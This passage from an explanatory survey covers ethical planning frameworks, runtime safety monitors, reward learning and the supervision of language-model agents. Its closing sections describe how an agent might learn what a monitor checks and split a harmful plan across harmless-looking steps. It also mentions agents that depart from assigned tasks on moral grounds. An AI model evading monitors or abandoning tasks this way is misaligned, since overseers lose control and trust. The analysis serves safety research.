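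The stricter forbidden-state rule and the cautious exemplars have identical prices on all three trips. Both allow the car to drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, so two theories that philosophers regard as very different produce the same speed rule. The last row is harder to explain, because the paper describes the second exemplar setting as the cautious trajectories plus a further set. By the paper's definition, an action is permitted if any exemplar took it, so adding trajectories can only widen the choice and should not raise the price. The experiment presumably used only trajectories that were both cautious and clear of the places to be avoided.

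### Seven developers

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether the separation helps the people who build such systems. Seven experts in planning and robotics, who all had experience with MDPs but none with ethics, had to make the simulated car meet certain requirements. It could drive above the limit in light pedestrian traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task twice, in random order, once by editing the reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance.

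With the duties framework, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the policies from edited rewards either broke the rules too often or were slower than necessary. The framework also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for editing rewards.

The study had only seven participants, and its requirement suited the framework. "At most once on average" translates directly into a penalty of one per violation and a tolerance of one. Editing rewards suits this requirement poorly, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without random choices, and such a policy will rarely average exactly one violation. A requirement such as "weigh delay against risk at this rate" would have suited a reward function better. The study therefore shows that constraints are easier to use when the requirement is a limit. The experimenters supplied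 the limits, so the study did not test whether developers can choose good ones.

### Including other road users

A rule about speed protects pedestrians without representing any of them. Utilitarianism and some other theories require the system to consider how each affected party would fare. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a model of the moral community, meaning everyone whose welfare counts in the decision. It gives each member a set of possible states and a value for each state. They use it for three further principles:

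- Act utilitarianism permits an action only if the total expected value for all members is within a tolerance of the highest total available.
- The Golden Rule, in their version, permits an action only if it lowers no member's expected value by more than a tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, asks people to choose without knowing their own circumstances. The framework ignores certain features, such as who has right of way, and requires the system's value to be within a tolerance of every other member's in otherwise matching states.

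The utilitarian and Golden Rule versions also require information about where the other members are likely to be and how the system's actions will affect them, so generating their constraints takes a lot of computation. If every member has as many states as the system, doubling that number multiplies the worst-case computation by about 16, compared with about 4 for the veil of ignorance. In practice, many of the effects have zero probability and the computer can skip them. Nashed and colleagues computed policies in under a second for problems with four members and about 100 states each.

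They tried the principles on a car with right of way where two lanes merge. At each step it could continue or let another car in, and without a constraint it always continued. The outcome depended on the principle and its tolerance:

| Principle | Low tolerance | Middle | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Always lets others in (below 1.80) | Mixed (1.80 to 3.80) | Always continues |
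| Golden Rule | Mixed (below 0.48) | – | Always continues |
| Golden Rule, added accident risk | No policy (below 0.50) | – | Always continues |
| Veil of ignorance, right of way hidden | No policy (below 1.69) | – | Always continues |

Act utilitarianism always yields a policy, because some action always has the highest total utility, but unlike the Golden Rule, it does not limit how much one driver may lose. With the added accident risk, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule at low tolerances. Nashed and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes developers stop and rethink. Leaving aside policies with random choices, the veil of ignorance either ruled out every policy or left the car's behaviour unchanged.

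In another test, Nashed and colleagues replaced the information about how the car affects others with a uniform guess. Under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, the car then always continued, at every tolerance including zero. This has worrying implications for safety, because the car fully satisfied its moral constraint but behaved exactly like the car without one.

### Rules for a system that is unsure of its state

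All these results assume that the system knows its state. The 2020 paper noted that a POMDP could replace the MDP, and Svegliato and co-authors extended the framework to partial observability in a paper at the ICRA robotics conference in 2024.

The extension changes how absolute prohibitions work, as well as the model. The car with a 2.4% belief in a hidden cyclist has a sensor that sometimes misses cyclists, so no number of clear readings will bring the belief to exactly zero. A rule against any chance of driving into a cyclist's path would keep the car waiting forever. Absolute prohibitions therefore need a threshold, and someone has to decide how small a chance of harm the car may ignore. Penalty rules can still be used. With a penalty of 500 for endangering a cyclist, crossing now has an expected penalty of about 12, which the planner can compare with the tolerance. The computation also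 gets harder, because a POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs and the linear program needs a finite list of states.

### Who chooses the theory

One objection to the approach is that no philosopher would recognise a list of forbidden states as divine command theory, or a set of recorded drives as virtue. Svegliato and colleagues concede that their frameworks are simplified and may miss nuances of the theories, and they invite others to build richer ones. The identical prices of morality in the city experiment suggest that the theories' names matter little at this level of detail, and a stakeholder would learn more from the rule itself.

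The 2021 paper also accepts that someone still has to choose the rule. It presents the method as no substitute for deliberation, advises developers against picking a theory because it is easy to implement, and recommends that they seek continual feedback from the people affected. It also proposes documentation for owners, so that a car's manual would state, for example, that its rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife.

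When stakeholders disagree, the paper suggests requiring a policy to satisfy several principles at once. That works if the policies they allow overlap, but each principle shrinks the set of acceptable policies and may leave it empty. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) designed a planner that always returns a policy, even when moral theories conflict. It evaluates each policy in hindsight from every possible outcome. There is cause for regret if, under some theory, another policy led to a better outcome and was already preferable when the choice was made. The planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes with cause for regret, counting an outcome once for each objection to it, and picks the policy with the lowest total.

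Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from a neighbour, Carla. In a simple version, Hal has a 16% chance of survival if he waits for a delivery. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live; otherwise, one or both die. Two moral theories apply with equal rank, one that counts deaths and one that forbids stealing. Waiting scores 0.84 because it violates the first theory whenever Hal dies. Stealing scores 1.0 because it violates the second in every outcome. The rule therefore selects waiting, which has the lower score, despite Hal's 84% chance of death. In a longer version, which separated Hal's welfare from Carla's and let Hal leave money, the planner selected taking the insulin even with the ban on stealing included. It selected waiting if Carla's life took priority over Hal's.

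Kolker and colleagues consider it a limitation of the constraint approach that the planner may find no moral policy, while Nashed and colleagues consider it a benefit. They differ partly because of timing. Finding no moral policy is a useful warning before deployment, but a car already in traffic has to do something. Kolker and colleagues also exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This would rule out the half-fast policy in the park example. They also reverse the priorities, so that their planner minimises moral objections among the policies that stay within a budget for the task. The budget prevents a system that manages investments, for example, from bankrupting the business by donating to charity.

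Other recent work also handles moral conflicts outside the reward function. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a partial ordering of the agent's reasons to settle conflicts between obligations. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) study agents that may depart from an assigned task when a moral obligation arises during it. Two of their designs use the same mix of utilitarian and duty-based reasoning but behave quite differently, because only one also tries to preserve its commitment to the task.

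### A guarantee about the model

The linear program guarantees that the policy satisfies the constraint in the model. Svegliato and colleagues state that compliance in the real world is only as good as the task model, the framework and the ethical context. If a car's model leaves out cyclists, its policy can satisfy every rule about cyclists in the model and still break those rules on the road. The lane-merging experiment had the same gap by design because it counted only other motorists as members of the moral community.

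In their 2023 survey, Nashed and colleagues call the fidelity of the model the most important and most fallible assumption in sequential decision-making. But even an accurate model can lead to unfair decisions. In their example, a power company must sometimes cut off a neighbourhood, and it chooses which one using the true probability of a shortage in each. If past neglect of the local infrastructure raised that probability, and the neglect followed racial lines, the power cuts under the optimal policy will follow them too. A rule about individual decisions may not catch this pattern. Research on fairness in prediction looks for such patterns by comparing outcomes across groups, but Nashed and colleagues found no work on auditing planning systems this way.

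In 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of no ethical planner in use in the real world. They argue that simulation cannot establish how well such a system would behave, because the simulated world is usually built on the same assumptions as the model. Faults in a decision-making model are nearly impossible to find until the system acts in the real world, where testing is expensive, slow and often unsafe.

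## Safety checks that run beside the task, and the work at Berkeley, 2021 to 2026

A system needs protection while it acts if some faults in its model appear only then. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022) propose safety checks that run throughout the task. They accept that experts cannot guarantee safety in every scenario, however carefully they specify the model. The group had presented a first version at a workshop in 2021, according to Oregon State University, where co-author Sandhya Saisubramanian became a professor.

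The design has three kinds of component:

- a task process, which does the assigned job;
- several safety processes, which run in parallel with it, each watching for one hazard and recommending adjustments;
- a conflict resolver, which arbitrates when the recommendations clash.

The choice of adjustment depends on severity, which is how serious the safety concern is, and interference, which is how much the remedy disrupts the task. For example, a rover that stops at every small obstacle is unlikely to tip over, but it explores little. Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, describes the aim as detecting safety violations and recovering quickly while interfering as little as possible with the task. This suggests that safety comes first and that interference decides between remedies that are about equally safe.

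### Two hazards and three speeds

An invented case shows why the system needs a resolver. A rover is crossing loose sand as a dust storm approaches. Driving slowly reduces the risk of slipping but keeps the rover in the storm's path for longer. One safety process watches for slipping and another watches the storm, and each scores every speed from 0 (harmless) to 10 (disastrous):

| Speed | Severity: slipping | Severity: storm | Higher of the two | Time lost |
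|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 7 | 7 | 20 min |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 min |
| Fast | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 min |

The slipping process scores the slow speed best, and the storm process scores the fast one best. If the resolver minimizes the higher of the two severities and considers lost time only to break ties, it picks the medium speed. To find that compromise, it needs scores for all three speeds. If each process reported only its best-scoring speed, the resolver would have to choose between a severity of 7 and a severity of 8.

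The result also depends on how the resolver treats lost time. A penalty for each minute would create the same kind of tipping point as an edited reward function. The medium speed lowers severity by 4 points but takes 8 minutes longer, so if the penalty were above half a point per minute, the rover would drive fast despite the serious risk of slipping. Putting safety strictly first avoids this tipping point but can waste time, since the rover would delay for hours to reduce the severity from 4 to 3.9. Coarse severity levels would prevent that by treating such a small difference as a tie.

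Other UMass research puts the task first. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Zilberstein let a system reduce its side effects only if its task performance worsens by no more than a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 10 minutes, the rover would still choose the medium speed, but with 5 minutes it would have to drive fast. Putting the task first makes more sense for nuisances than for dangers. When Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed 183 people about robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars in 2021, respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that were not safety-critical, though they wanted as few as possible.

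Svegliato and colleagues tested their design on a simulated planetary rover and found it effective. Like the group's earlier simulations, this test covers only the hazards that someone has specified.

### Adjusting the task or taking it over

Safety processes run throughout the task, can respond to several hazards at once, and let the task continue in modified form, whereas the exception handlers that Svegliato and colleagues designed in 2019 suspend the task and run one at a time. But a dedicated handler is better suited to getting a car round a parked lorry, which requires a sequence of manoeuvres and not just an adjustment to speed. A car might well need both designs.

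Dividing the work by hazard keeps each process simple, but the processes can miss interactions between hazards. In the rover example, dust might cover the cameras and make it harder to avoid the loosest sand. If the slipping process doesn't account for the storm, its score of 3 for the medium speed is too low, and the resolver cannot detect the error from the scores alone.

Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical machines use a related arrangement called runtime assurance. A monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple, trusted one when it detects danger. Danbing Seto and colleagues described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 1998. The arrangement appeals to engineers because they can verify the simple controller and the switch even when the main controller is too complex to verify.

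Suppose a car travels at a steady 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another metre between checks, so the monitor must hand over once the obstacle is 11 metres away or less. With extra margin for any acceleration between checks, this argument holds whatever the main controller does. It requires accurate sensors, working brakes and a monitor that the main controller can't disable.

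A conflict resolver has more options than a switch, since it can slow the rover slightly instead of stopping the mission, but its guarantee is weaker. The rover's safety depends on the severity scores and on a task process that keeps operating under the adjustments, whereas runtime assurance relies on a fallback that engineers have already verified. Such a fallback doesn't always exist. Stopping the rover, for example, keeps it from slipping but leaves it in the storm.

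The fallback also tends to disrupt the task, as Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) note for autopilots in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*. They use reinforcement learning to train the monitor that decides when to hand over control, a decision that resembles the choice between stopping and continuing in Svegliato's work on planners. The monitor has to hand over in time to keep the aircraft safe, but not so often that the flight fails to achieve its purpose. Training can improve that balance, but a proof that the recovery controller is safe does not guarantee that a learned monitor will switch to it in time. Returning control to the main controller too early can also recreate the danger.

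Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) apply the idea to robots that run on the Robot Operating System, widely used software for connecting a robot's components. To prevent unsafe outcomes when components rely on probabilistic models, they place a formally verified safety supervisor beside the main system. As with the braking car, a proof about the supervisor's decisions is useful only if the supervisor receives accurate information.

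### Dividing time between a robot's parts

At Berkeley, Svegliato worked mostly on systems that learn what people want, but one project continued his earlier research on planning time. Robots combine many algorithms, for tasks such as recognising objects and planning movements, that compete for the same computing time. *Formal Composition of Robotic Systems as Contract Programs* (Nakamura, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats each of these as a contract algorithm, which must receive its time limit before it starts. The planners in Svegliato's 2018 paper could instead be interrupted at any moment.

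Suppose a robot has 10 seconds to recognise an object and plan how to grasp it, and succeeds only if both steps do:

| Recognition time | Planning time | Chance of correct recognition | Chance of a good plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 7 s | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 s | 6 s | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5 s | 5 s | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Starting from the first row, moving one second to recognition helps the robot, but moving another hurts it. The paper's method, a form of hill climbing, makes such transfers until none helps. It also handles programs with branches and loops, where the robot doesn't know in advance which parts will run or how many times. The result is only locally optimal, so a very different division of time could be better. Zilberstein and Russell had shown in 1996 that a general version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large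 case exactly in a reasonable time.

Nakamura and colleagues' method outperformed the baselines on a simulated robot that picks up and places objects. However, choosing the limits requires knowing how each algorithm's quality grows with time, so the method again needs the performance profiles that the 2018 stopping method was meant to avoid.

### Choosing whom to ask

Whereas a competence-aware system learns from whoever supervises it, the Berkeley work on reward learning asks which person to consult. In reward learning, a system infers a reward function from people's judgements, often by asking which of two outcomes they prefer. A common model of the answers is

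P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))),

where u_A and u_B are the true values of the outcomes and β measures how reliably the teacher, the person answering, picks the better one.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), including Svegliato, found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable teacher is often more informative. In the formula, a teacher with β = 10 almost always prefers A, whether A is better by 1 point or by 3. A teacher with β = 1 prefers A about 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. Over many answers, the second teacher's error rate reveals the size of the difference, which a system needs to know when deciding whether a gamble is worthwhile. The inference relies on knowing how noisy the teacher is and on the mistakes being random. A teacher who consistently misunderstands the question would mislead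 the system, however many answers it collected.

Rachel Freedman, a Berkeley researcher, led the follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with Svegliato, Wray and Russell. At each step, the system either chooses an option for its reward or pays a teacher to compare two outcomes. The teachers differ in reliability, expertise and price. The system keeps a belief about what it does not know and uses it to plan its questions, much as the 2019 exception controller could choose to observe an obstacle before passing it. The method outperformed simpler strategies on two problems modelled on recommending research papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines, because it chose both when to ask and which teacher to ask.

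### Helping without knowing the goal

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Svegliato, is about an assistant that helps a person without being told the goal. The researchers model this as an assistance game, in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant must infer the goal from the person's actions. If someone building a house lays a row of stone blocks, for example, the assistant could extend the row or wait until it is clearer whether it is a wall or a path.

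AssistanceZero was tested in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The exception controller updated a probability for each of its few types of obstacle, but a system could not do this for so many goals. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses the predictions in a tree search over possible futures. It is based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In simulation, it outperformed assistants trained with standard reinforcement learning or by imitation. In a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

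The main advance for reliability is that the system can plan under uncertainty about its objective at a larger scale than was previously possible. Its weak point is its model of the person, because if it wrongly predicts how people act, it will draw wrong conclusions about what they want. A misplaced block is easy to remove in Minecraft, but a robot working on a real building would need to be much more cautious about acting on a guess.

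Svegliato also co-wrote two papers on language model security. *Tensor Trust* (2023), led by Sam Toyer, uses an online game to collect prompt injections, which are inputs that override a model's instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), led by Alexandra Souly, provides a benchmark for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

### Supervising language model agents

Other researchers now apply similar supervision to language model agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action before the agent executes it. The monitor receives the task, the access policy, a limited record of earlier steps and the proposed action, then returns a verdict of "continue", "ask" or "stop". An "ask" verdict pauses the task for a clarifying question.

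For example, an agent tidying a shared folder might propose deleting someone else's files. The monitor could pause the task and ask whether the request covers those files. Its verdict also includes the constraint at issue, the likely harm and the earliest record that supports the intervention, so a person can check the reasoning afterwards. This is close to the "asks first" level of a competence-aware system, except that the monitor decides for each action whether it needs to ask.

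*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses metareasoning more directly. Its system, SolveBind, operates apps and websites, including ones with checks meant to block bots. A supervisor decides which proposed actions to carry out and how many recovery attempts to allow. The full system succeeded in 185 of 225 runs. Removing only the rule that gives priority to actions already supported by evidence reduced successes to 161. Removing only the limits on recovery raised successes to 188, but the average run took 3.7 times as long and used 2.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Svegliato's stopping papers address the same trade-off, since three more successes may not justify the extra time.

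The experiment measured success as task completion, so it shows the value of supervision for performance but provides little evidence of its value for safety. Song and colleagues also state that they borrow the separation between proposing and controlling actions from earlier supervisory systems, but not the formal guarantees. In the same field, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes runtime assurance contracts for high-risk AI agents and cites the original Simplex work.

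### Unlisted hazards and uncooperative agents

There are two main objections to applying Svegliato's designs to such agents. The first is that designers have to list the hazards in advance. This is already difficult for a rover, and a language model agent with access to email, files and the web can cause harm in many more ways. Some recent methods for agents have the same limitation. In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), which includes elderly care among its applications, engineers model the obstacles to each goal and set risk thresholds before deployment. The system monitors signals while it runs, but it interprets them using that earlier analysis.

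Learning can partly remove the need for a list of failure types. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), by Rabiee, Basich and colleagues in work with the UMass group, describes a robot that plans without such a list. Before deployment, the robot learns to predict when its perception will be wrong. In a new environment, it then learns which perception errors cause tasks to fail, and plans around them. The method outperformed a baseline that used failure frequencies in simulation, and the group also tested it on real robots. It can anticipate a failure that no one has named if the failure begins with a perception error. In the 2022 research on side effects, the system also learns penalties from human feedback or exploration, but someone must recognise the harm, or the system must cause it, before the system can learn to avoid it.

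The other objection is that these designs assume the task process will not evade its monitor. A route planner cannot deceive its safety processes because it has no representation of them. A language model agent may be able to infer what a monitor looks for and choose actions that will pass. SolveBind's developers built it to satisfy the checks applied to it, which are a kind of monitor. The intention was theirs rather than the software's, but the results show that software can be optimised against a check on its behaviour.

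Runtime assurance is the best available reply, because its guarantee holds even if the main controller does not cooperate, as long as the controller cannot alter the monitor, its sensors or the switch. *StepSafe* has part of this protection, since it can block an action before it takes effect. But its monitor checks a limited record of visible steps, and an agent could spread a harmful plan across steps that each look harmless. The braking car avoids this problem because physics determines the last moment at which it can stop, whereas no comparable formula identifies which email in a fraud is the last harmless one.
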